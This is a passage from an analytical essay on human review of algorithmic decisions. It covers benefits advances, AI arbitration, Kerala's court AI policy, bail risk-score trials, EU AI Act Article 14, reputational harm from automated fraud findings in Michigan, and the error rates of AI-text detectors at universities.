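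Elish's objection shows that a person can properly answer only for what they control. This doesn't mean the machine should decide, but it makes the argument for a human decision more demanding than the rules that are supposed to follow it. The argument supports the advice version of the norm, but gives almost no support to the approval version when the person signing lacks the time or the power to refuse. An office that can't give its reviewers that time and power would be more honest if it named the managers who set the threshold and the caseload and held them responsible for the refusals.

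### When the answer is yes

The argument should also allow for decisions that do not need a human. DWP approves most advances automatically, and the cleaner whose money arrives the same day has no obvious reason to complain that an official did not consider her request. She is happy with the decision, so she does not need reasons to help her challenge it. Waiting for an official would delay her money by a day or more and give her nothing she wants. Somebody should answer to taxpayers for the system as a whole, but the general kind of responsibility that Tasioulas finds too weak for individual refusals seems adequate for that.

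It follows that whether people are owed a human decision depends on whether they have something to lose, not simply on whether the decision affects their rights. The robot court experiments cannot show that most people agree, because John lost in every version. But if respect required a human decision whenever rights were affected, officials would have to read thousands of uncontested files for people who would rather have the money.

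Some approvals, however, leave someone worse off. If the cleaner asks for £500 and the system grants £300, she has been partly refused and has the usual interest in knowing why. An advance is a loan, so paying her too much leaves her with a larger debt. And where places are limited, as with daycare, approving one family may mean refusing another. A rule that lets software approve requests therefore has to define approval narrowly, as giving the person everything they asked for without disadvantaging anyone else or leading to a demand for repayment that the person could not have expected.

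### When both sides agree

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association opened its AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) says that people "remain at the core of every decision". The lawyer Dominic Sinnott explains that both parties must opt in. The AI then analyses their submissions and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes where necessary and issues. This is the approval version described earlier.

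An American Arbitration Association fact sheet from the previous month puts the savings at 35 per cent or more in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the service had not issued any awards by March 2026, but expected it to expand to other kinds of case later in the year. Four months without an award might mean that firms are reluctant to use the service, or only that suitable disputes take time to arise and the two sides rarely agree on much once a dispute has begun.

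The parties' consent answers most of the argument here. If people are owed a human decision, they can normally choose to give it up, just as they might give up a hearing to settle a claim by letter. Two construction companies with lawyers know what they are giving up for the lower price. They were going to argue on paper anyway, so they lose less than someone who wanted to speak. Role-reversibility also has little force, because the parties hire a private arbitrator to provide a service, not to exercise power on behalf of fellow citizens.

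Consent means much less when one side writes the terms. In the refund story from the robot court experiments, John had to go to arbitration because the seller's purchase conditions required it. If the conditions had also specified an AI arbitrator, he would have legally agreed to it, but probably without reading the clause and certainly without being able to change it. If the service were extended from construction firms to consumers, they would therefore need a real choice at the time of the dispute, including a human arbitrator they could afford.

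### Kerala's district courts

Most courts have been unwilling to go as far as the arbitrators. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* (2024), the Australian appeal judge Kristina Stern describes a strong belief in most countries that AI cannot and should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now. One of the firmest expressions of this belief is the *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools in District Judiciary* (2025), issued by the Kerala High Court in India. It bars judges in the state's district courts from using AI to arrive at any findings, reliefs, orders or judgments "under any circumstances", according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*.

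The policy also covers staff who assist the judges. Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025) reports that courts must keep detailed logs of every use of AI, including how they checked the output, and Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) adds that violations carry penalties. This is stricter than the assist-not-replace norm, under which a judge could read an AI system's suggested finding and then decide independently. Kerala excludes AI from the reasoning and allows it only for supporting tasks. This avoids moral crumple zones, because a judge who has done all the reasoning can fairly be held responsible for it.

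However, the rules do not apply to appeal courts, a difference that Jhalnia (2025) criticises in *Bench and Bot*. Nothing in the argument for a human decision justifies it. Someone who loses an appeal has the same claim to a judge who hears them and gives the real reasons. Appeal rulings also usually guide lower courts, so reasoning borrowed from AI could affect many more people.

Kerala's approach also has a drawback that the other two cases lack. Indian courts have more than 50 million pending cases, and The Leaflet's *What is the Kerala HC’s new AI policy all about?* cites an estimate that clearing them at the current rate would take over 300 years. A right to a human judge does little for litigants who die before their cases are heard. Defenders of the policy can point out that much of the delay comes from manual procedures and staff shortages, and that AI can transcribe testimony and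 organise caseloads without deciding anything. Those uses should come first, because they save time without denying litigants anything they are owed.

They may not be enough, and Tasioulas himself accepts that the value of a human decision has to be weighed against such benefits in each setting. A court could let both parties in a small money dispute choose an AI-drafted ruling, as the arbitrators do, and keep human judges for people who refuse. But a person who accepts an AI ruling to avoid a ten-year wait has not consented as freely as a construction firm that could have had a human arbitrator.

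## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Kerala's district judges may not use AI in their reasoning, but most institutions let it recommend an outcome and rely on a reviewer to catch its mistakes. One premise of the argument for letting AI decide was that adding a human reviewer does not reduce the number of mistakes. Whether that is true depends on how many of the machine's errors the reviewer corrects and how many new ones the reviewer makes.

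### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a machine gives the wrong answer in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly reverses a share *w* of the machine's correct answers. The errors left at the end are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer added, so the final error rate is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

If the machine is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, a reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of its errors leaves 60. If the same reviewer wrongly reverses 5 per cent of the 900 correct answers, that adds 45 errors. The total is 105, an error rate of 10.5 per cent, which is slightly worse than the 10 per cent without review. This happens even though the reviewer is much better at leaving correct answers alone than at finding errors, because the machine gives nine correct answers for every wrong one.

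Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* is the share of its correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. This condition is harder to meet when the machine makes fewer errors.

| Machine's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Highest *w* at which a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors still helps |
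|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 17.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 4.4% |
| 2% | 20 | 0.8% |

Experiments fit this pattern. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI worked on a task together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in tasks that involved making a decision. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, but when it wasn't, the combination did better than either. This is a demanding comparison, since a combination can fail it and still do better than the unaided human.

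Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The formula supports this only if reviewers change their behaviour. If the share of errors they correct (*c*) and the share of correct answers they spoil (*w*) stay fixed at ordinary values, a lower machine error rate (*e*) always lowers the final error rate. But suppose a machine's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. Its reviewers used to correct 40 per cent of its errors and spoil 1 per cent of its correct answers. Now they trust it so much that they correct none of its errors, though they still spoil 1 per cent of its correct answers. The final error rate is about 6.9 per cent both before and after.

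How much a reviewer helps also depends on which cases they see. In the invented example of requests for an advance, 86 per cent of the people flagged at the low threshold were honest. If DWP refused everyone it flagged, almost any reviewer who read the files would reduce the errors, but one who signed every refusal unread would correct none. Human review is therefore most useful when most flags are wrong, as in many searches for something rare, such as fraud.

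The formula has two limits. It counts every error equally, although refusing a hungry family is worse than paying someone a little too much. Also, *c* depends on what the reviewer can see. If the tax record still shows wages from the cleaner's old job, even a careful reviewer who checks only that record will miss the mistake.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias lowers *c*, and it can do so in two ways. A housing officer may read a doctor's letter about frequent seizures and still accept a low vulnerability score, or may see the score and never open the letter. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), a study of how frontline officials use AI recommendations, reports that researchers have found automation bias in highly automated settings such as aviation and health care.

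Selective adherence is the tendency to follow a machine's advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. An officer who suspects that applicants exaggerate will accept a low score and look for faults in a high one. This can both lower *c* and raise *w*, because the officer leaves errors that match the suspicion and reverses correct answers that don't. It is also harder to detect than automation bias, because an officer who overrides the machine in 15 per cent of cases looks independent unless a manager examines which cases they were. *‘Just like I thought’* found that officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgement. That is sensible if their judgement is good, but the AI will seldom correct them when their judgement is poor.

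Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both tendencies in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants read about teachers and saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether a person or an algorithm had made it.

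The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither tendency. The researchers ran it shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and they suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to resist selective adherence, though perhaps only while they remember the scandal.

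These experiments compared deference to a machine with deference to an expert, so they don't show that people defer little to machines, though they are often read as evidence against automation bias. People who deferred a great deal to both would have produced the same result. When a machine wrongly refuses someone's claim, the chance that a reviewer corrects the error depends on how much the reviewer defers to the machine, not on whether a human adviser would have been just as persuasive.

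Interviews also suggest that officials don't simply follow algorithmic tools. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked frontline officials how they used these tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. But officials may not notice their own deference, or may not want to admit it to an interviewer, so records of their decisions are better evidence.

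### A risk score in Dane County and Utah

The best such records come from randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that many American courts use for bail. It turns a defendant's age and criminal history into ratings of how likely they are to miss court or be arrested again. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. Both are fixed calculations with nine inputs, far simpler than current AI.

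In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners decide at a short hearing after an arrest whether the person must pay cash bail to be released. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the commissioners the PSA score in a randomly chosen half of hearings, then followed the defendants for two years. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the score changed decisions modestly. Among defendants with the second-highest rating for new crime, commissioners released 45 per cent without payment when they saw the score and 58 per cent when they didn't.

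These changes made no detectable difference to new arrests, missed court dates or days in jail. Police arrested 28 per cent of defendants for a new offence in the group with the score and 27 per cent in the group without it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data on 1,891 of these cases to test whether the score made decisions more accurate. As in New York, nobody could observe what a person held on cash bail would have done if released without it. Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose that 75 per cent of defendants in each group would have stayed out of trouble if released without cash bail. If 60 per cent of the first group are released this way and stay out of trouble, commissioners must have imposed needless bail on another 15 per cent. If the figure is 63 per cent in the second group, needless bail has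 fallen to 12 per cent. The 3-point difference would be the same whatever the true share was, so researchers can measure the change in errors without knowing the number of errors.

Seeing the machine's recommendation did not significantly change how often commissioners agreed with it. They agreed in 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and in about 75 per cent after seeing it. When it recommended cash bail, commissioners who saw it still released 48 per cent of defendants without payment. They were right to be sceptical. Always following the recommendation would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the commissioners made, mainly by imposing bail on more people who didn't need it.

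In Dane County, therefore, the human reviewers did catch many of the machine's errors. But their decisions were just as good without its advice, so the county gained nothing by providing it. Griffin and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that the score was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones, and that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision, so no reviewer could have improved outcomes much.

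A newer trial in four Utah counties covered 9,855 people. Judges there made the first bail decision online from a paper file, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report that these judges were much harsher than the PSA. When it recommended release without bail, judges imposed bail in 80 per cent of cases if they couldn't see the recommendation and in 72 per cent if they could. When it recommended against release, they imposed bail about 85 per cent of the time either way.

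Whether the Utah judges did better with the score depends on how harmful one thinks unnecessary bail is. Imai and colleagues calculated the results under many weightings, and decisions made with the score were generally better under those that treated cash bail as very harmful. They also point out that a risk score predicts only what a person will do if released, not whether bail would change that, so two defendants with the same score may need different decisions.

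Officials in both places often disagreed with the score, even when they could see it. This is evidence against the idea that people nearly always follow a machine's recommendation, but it doesn't show whether the officials disagreed in the right cases.

### Judges who override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied that question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city received a risk score for each defendant and could override the resulting recommendation for any reason. They did so in 18 per cent of cases, rejecting 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

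A lenient judge will see more released defendants reoffend because more are free, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, they estimated what would have happened had the court released the 80 with the algorithm's lowest scores instead. On average, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' choices than under the algorithm's, an increase of about 15 per cent.

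Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. Random overrides reverse the same share of errors as of correct answers, so *c* equals *w*, and they raise the final error rate whenever the machine is right more than half the time.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, but they seem to have been better at using information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges put too much weight on facts such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues (2025)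 kept these findings in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

This is the strongest evidence that review can make decisions worse, but the review was cursory. The judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked no questions. They had little chance of learning the kind of fact that changed a magistrate's mind in Harris County. Dane County's commissioners did hold hearings, and they did better than their score. The hearings may explain the difference, or the city may have had a better score, since its designers had built and tested it on local defendants.

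### When an override is not a mistake

Counting errors requires agreement about the aim of the decision, and judges in Virginia did not share the aim of the state's risk score. In the early 2000s the state began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies so that courts could keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared otherwise similar people whose scores fell just on either side of the low-risk cutoff. Those classed as low-risk were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Although the score influenced judges, fewer than half of the people it recommended for an alternative to prison received one.

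The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time. One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who get high risk scores because young people reoffend more. The chance of imprisonment for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had always followed the recommendations.

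If reoffending were the only measure of success, much of this leniency would count as error. The judges could answer that young people are less to blame, which courts have long accepted as a reason for a shorter sentence. They had to weigh more than the risk of reoffending, which was all the score predicted. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the deviations as suggesting "alternative objectives". The judges Angelova and colleagues studied have a weaker claim to this defence, because the law there required them to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or commit a crime.

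### Time, blame and feedback

Reviewers are short of time in most offices. An official who must review 300 files in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. If the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the official will read, on average, 49 sound recommendations for every faulty one. A colleague who signs them all unread will finish much sooner with nearly the same results, and a manager who counts only completed files will think the colleague is better at the job.

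In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some did better by working out where the AI tended to go wrong and concentrating on borderline marks. This was a small workshop study that did not measure how many errors people caught, but it suggests that telling reviewers to check everything works poorly when they don't have time to do so.

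Fear of blame affects which errors reviewers are willing to risk. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than imprisoning someone who wouldn't have. A risk score can reduce this fear by giving judges something to point to if a decision turns out badly. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could be used only to recommend longer sentences, yet sentences fell overall after its introduction. The researchers suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency, though they could not confirm it.

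Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found similar behaviour in bail decisions. When judges received a recommendation to be lenient, lenient decisions in borderline cases rose by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. This suggests that the judges valued having a recommendation to point to if things went wrong.

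Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to follow the machine. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. For a reviewer worried about criticism, following the machine's recommendation is often the safest choice, because the reviewer alone is responsible for an override.

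Reviewers also learn little from their mistakes. Judges may read in the newspaper about a dangerous person they freed, but they will never find out that someone they jailed was harmless. A benefits officer who wrongly refuses a claim hears about it only if the claimant appeals. This one-sided feedback leads reviewers to believe that caution works, even when most of their cautious decisions are wrong. It may also help explain why the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city reacted so strongly to one violent case.

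### Green's objection to oversight rules

In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms do harm. He drew on evidence that people are bad at this oversight. If so, a human reviewer provides little protection, but the promise of one makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system it could not otherwise defend. The agency can answer any complaint about errors by pointing to the reviewer, who then takes the blame. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's conclusion that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". The experiments on AI judges give his argument some support, since even a cursory human review made the procedure seem fairer.

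Green proposed shifting the main burden from the individual reviewer to "institutional oversight," as Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) note in *AI and Human Oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

The bail studies support part of Green's case. They show that a human with the power to override does not reliably improve decisions, so an agency has no excuse for assuming otherwise. But Dane County's commissioners resisted a weak score, and a tenth of the mid-Atlantic judges outperformed a good one. People can review scores well under some conditions, so the problem may be how organisations set up the review. Green could reply that organisations have little reason to set it up well, since good review costs money and poor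 review looks the same from outside. That seems right, so anyone defending human review has to explain how outsiders could tell good review from poor.

### How to design a review that works

Faas and colleagues draw on a philosophical account by Sterz and colleagues, which holds that human overseers are effective only if they meet four conditions. They must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to recognise an error, be in control of themselves (which rules out someone who is exhausted), and want to do the job properly. Most rules on human review deal with the first condition, while time pressure, fear of blame and lack of feedback mainly weaken the other three.

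In one method, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the machine's, and a second official settles any disagreement. Suppose the machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the reviewer and the second official are each wrong in 15 per cent, and their errors are independent. The machine and the reviewer will disagree in 22 per cent of cases and make the same mistake in 1.5 per cent. After the second official settles the disagreements, the final error rate is 4.8 per cent, less than half the machine's. Real errors are rarely independent, because everyone may be relying on the same faulty record, so the true gain would be smaller. The method also requires a person to decide every case in full, which removes most of the saving from automation. An office that can't afford this could use the method on a random sample of cases.

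**Seeded test errors** are known mistakes in invented cases that the office mixes into the reviewer's queue. The office then counts how many the reviewer catches. Similarly, airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 seeded errors, the estimate of *c* is 40 per cent, plus or minus roughly 14 points. The office also needs some seeded correct cases to estimate *w*, or it will reward reviewers who reject everything. Seeding makes errors less rare, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking, and the results give them feedback they otherwise lack. It works only if the invented cases look real and no seeded decision reaches a real person's account.

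The office keeps a log of each override, the reason for it and, where possible, what happened afterwards. A low override rate alone doesn't show whether the machine is accurate or reviewers have stopped reading. But if the log is linked to outcomes, the office could use it to identify reviewers like the best 10 per cent of bail judges and help others learn from them. If only overrides need a written reason, agreeing becomes the easier choice, as it was for the visa caseworkers who had to justify approving a red application. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of agreements would reduce this problem.

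The office protects review time by setting a maximum number of cases per day, based on how long a proper review takes, and letting the queue grow when more arrive. Managers will find this measure the hardest to accept because they can see the delay but not the errors it prevents. Without it, the other measures probably won't achieve much. A reviewer with 84 seconds can't form an independent decision, and testing reviewers with seeded errors would only record their failure to catch them.

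There is still little direct evidence that these measures work in offices that decide about people's rights. The studies of judges show why they might help, and the workshops show what reviewers say they need, but neither compared a well-designed review with an ordinary one. Seeded errors are therefore especially useful, because they test the review as well as improve it. They also partly meet Green's demand for evidence. If an agency measures *e*, *c* and *w* in a pilot and finds that its reviewers add as many errors as they remove, it should change the review or abandon the system before it affects anyone.

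The measures suit decisions with a checkable answer. They are harder to apply where a language model recommends how to interpret a standard, because people must agree on the correct reading before they can seed an error. The reviewer will also face a fluent argument instead of a number. Reviewers may find a model's errors harder to spot than those of a bail score, since thorough reasoning is weak evidence that the model is right, but the court trials so far have tested only simple scores.

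### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Its aim, which Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article names explicitly.

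When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Another provision, Article 26, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June the Parliament and the Council postponed them by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. For AI built into regulated products,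 the industry body Leaseurope gives the date as 2 August 2028.

Article 14 requires more than a signature, but it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and reviewers who know about automation bias may still defer to the machine. A benefits agency could train its staff about the bias, let them reverse any decision, and still not know whether they notice one error in ten. The postponement gives deployers more than a year to find out, and a few hundred cases with planted errors would be enough for a first estimate.

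## Decisions that accuse people and damage their reputations

An office can plant errors in a reviewer's queue because a wrong decision harms nobody until it takes effect. An accusation can do harm sooner, because people often act on a suspicion before anyone has finished checking it. Uber drivers lost access to their work when software flagged them for suspected fraud, before anyone had shown that they committed it.

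A person suffers reputational harm when others come to think worse of them. Suppose DWP wrongly refuses the cleaner an advance. Once it finds the mistake, it can pay her, and nobody else needs to know. Now suppose an investigator phones her new employer to ask about suspected fraud. The harm starts with the call, even if the investigation clears her a week later. The employer may mention the call to a colleague or quietly stop offering her extra shifts, and DWP can't control either. Even if DWP withdraws the accusation, the employer may still wonder whether she got away with fraud.

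### Stigma-plus

American constitutional law treats these two losses very differently. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking away a person's life, liberty or property without due process, which generally includes notice and a hearing. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether reputation counts as liberty or property.

Before Christmas 1972, two police chiefs in the Louisville area sent about 800 merchants a flyer with photographs of "active shoplifters". One showed Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer whom police had arrested for shoplifting the year before. He had pleaded not guilty, and no court had decided the charge. A judge dismissed it shortly after the flyer went out. Davis kept his job, but his supervisor warned him that he "had best not find himself in a similar situation".

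In *Paul v. Davis*, the US Supreme Court held that reputation alone is neither liberty nor property. To claim due process, a person whom the state has defamed must also have lost something such as a job or a legal right. Lawyers call this the stigma-plus rule. Five years earlier, the Court had struck down a Wisconsin law that let officials forbid the sale of alcohol to named heavy drinkers without first hearing from them. In *Davis*, the Court explained that the woman who had challenged that law had lost the right to buy alcohol as well as her good name. It gave a similar explanation for a ruling in favour of suspended pupils, who had lost their legal right to attend school.

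The majority feared that otherwise almost any injury by an official would become a constitutional claim, and it noted that state law already let people sue for defamation. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that the majority had not checked whether Kentucky law would give Davis a remedy. A hearing beforehand could also have kept Davis's photograph out of the flyer, while a defamation suit comes only after 800 merchants have read it.

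Mitnick (2009), in *Procedural Due Process and Reputational Harm*, warns that the rule leaves states free to label people as potential terrorists, gang members or child abusers without triggering due process. If a state agency circulated the names of claimants whom an AI system rated as likely fraudsters, and did nothing else to them, the Constitution would presumably not require a hearing. Benefit claimants, students at public universities and people under arrest usually stand to lose more than their reputations, so they have some right to due process. But that right arises only with the further loss, and by then the accusation may have been circulating for weeks.

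### How many flagged people are guilty

An accusation deserves less weight if most of the people a system flags are innocent. Suppose a university runs essays by 1,000 students through a detector that catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. If 10 of the students cheated, the detector would flag about 9 of them, along with about 20 students who did not cheat.

| Base rate of cheating | Cheats flagged | Honest students flagged | Share of flagged students who cheated |
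|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 20 | 31% |
| 5% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 12% | 108 | about 18 | 86% |

The detector is the same in every row, but at the lowest base rate most flagged students are honest, like most flagged claimants in the invented example of requests for an advance. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of cheats the detector catches and *f* the share of honest students it wrongly flags, the share of flagged students who cheated is:

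*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A flagged student is as likely to be innocent as guilty when *b*, the share of students who cheat, equals *f*/(*t* + *f*), where *t* is the share of cheats the detector flags and *f* is the share of honest students it flags. For this detector, *b* would be about 2.2 per cent. If 1 per cent of students cheat, a flagged student is 31 per cent likely to have cheated, but a tutor who hears that the detector clears 98 per cent of honest students could easily conclude that the likelihood is 98 per cent.

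Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first choose the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then set the detector's threshold to stay within it. This is a sensible way to limit how many honest people an institution accuses, but it doesn't determine how likely a flagged student is to have cheated. If 1 per cent of students cheated, and the detector could still catch 90 per cent of them under a strict cap of 0.5 per cent, the same university would flag about 5 honest students along with 9 cheats.

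Repeated testing increases a student's risk of being falsely flagged. A student who submits 40 honest essays during a degree, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false flag, has a 33 per cent chance of at least one. The errors probably cluster on students whose style resembles a machine's. Fewer students would then face a false flag, but some would face several, and a tutor might take the third as proof of cheating when it has the same cause as the first.

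### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

By 2010 Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan (2024). In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. It ran MiDAS on new claims and on claims from the previous six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Reviewing old claims would have put many more honest people under review, some of whom had probably thrown away the papers that would have cleared them.

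The state later admitted that nobody had double-checked MiDAS's conclusions and that automatically imposing large fines had made matters worse (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*). Of the findings that no human reviewed, 93 per cent were wrong. If about 1 claimant in 100 commits fraud, a flag that is right 7 times in 100 might still be a reasonable basis for phoning the claimant, but MiDAS treated such flags as findings of guilt.

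Human involvement might not have been enough to fix this. In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was re-examining about 28,000 other fraud cases from the same period and had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If these were the cases that staff had handled, involving staff halved the error rate but still left nearly half the accusations false.

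About 40,000 people were falsely accused between 2013 and 2015, according to Michigan Public (2022). One of them, Vela, described working 12-hour days after the state started taking money from Vela's pay. When the agency announced $20.8 million in refunds, Michigan Building Trades, a labour organisation, reported that state lawmakers said some families had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

The state returned the money it had taken but fought claims for further damages up to the Michigan Supreme Court, where it lost in 2022. It then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Only people whose pay or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015 could claim, and lawyers identified about 8,100 of them, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The settlement averages roughly $2,500 each before legal fees. Four other claimants reached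 a separate $180,000 settlement with the contractors who built the system, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

These payments addressed the financial loss better than the reputational one. A state has to involve the employer to take money from someone's pay, and the employer may then learn of the accusation. The employer isn't informed when the worker gets a refund years later.

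### AI-text detectors at universities

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Many early ones measured how predictable the wording was, because language models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language often do the same, since they have fewer words to choose from. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-written, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6 per cent, so students who used AI this way would have been less likely to be flagged than those who didn't.

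The best current detectors are far better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Among applicants who wrote before ChatGPT was available, the detector GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent and another, Pangram, 0.3 per cent. International applicants were no more likely to be wrongly flagged. The research organisation Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages by established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. The detectors also missed 10 to 18 per cent of AI passages that imitated a particular author's style, so a careful cheat has a fair chance of escaping detection.

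These results don't extend to every detector. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that detectors' false positive rates ranged from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent on the same academic texts by non-native writers. Jabarian and Imas found that an older open-source detector wrongly flagged 31 to 78 per cent of human passages, depending on the genre. None of the tests that favoured Pangram and GPTZero included Turnitin, the detector that many universities bought along with their plagiarism software.

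The base rate of AI use is also higher than it used to be. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the higher education think tank HEPI, reports that 12 per cent of British undergraduates surveyed in 2026 had put AI-generated text straight into their assessed work, up from 3 per cent in 2024. The base rate for any one essay is probably lower, since a student may do this only once. In the master's programme, where applicants had to attest that they had not used AI, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56 per cent of applicants in 2025. If it still wrongly flagged only 0.8 per cent of honest applicants, fewer than 2 in 100 of those flagged were innocent.

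Critics doubt that detectors' old error rates still hold. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers measure false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, whereas today's students read AI text constantly and may start to write like it. A university could partly address this by testing the detector on essays that students write under supervision, but it would still have to estimate how many students cheat to know how likely a flag is to be correct. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) explains that, on Bassett and colleagues' figures, the chance that a flagged essay involved AI could be anywhere from less than 50 per cent to more than 95 per cent, even if the detector's false positive rate is 1 per cent.

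A correct flag can also support a false accusation. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten. A student who drafts an essay in imperfect English and asks a chatbot to polish it may be breaking the rules in one course but not in another. The tutor can't determine from the flag whether the student broke the course's rules, or whether the student understood them.

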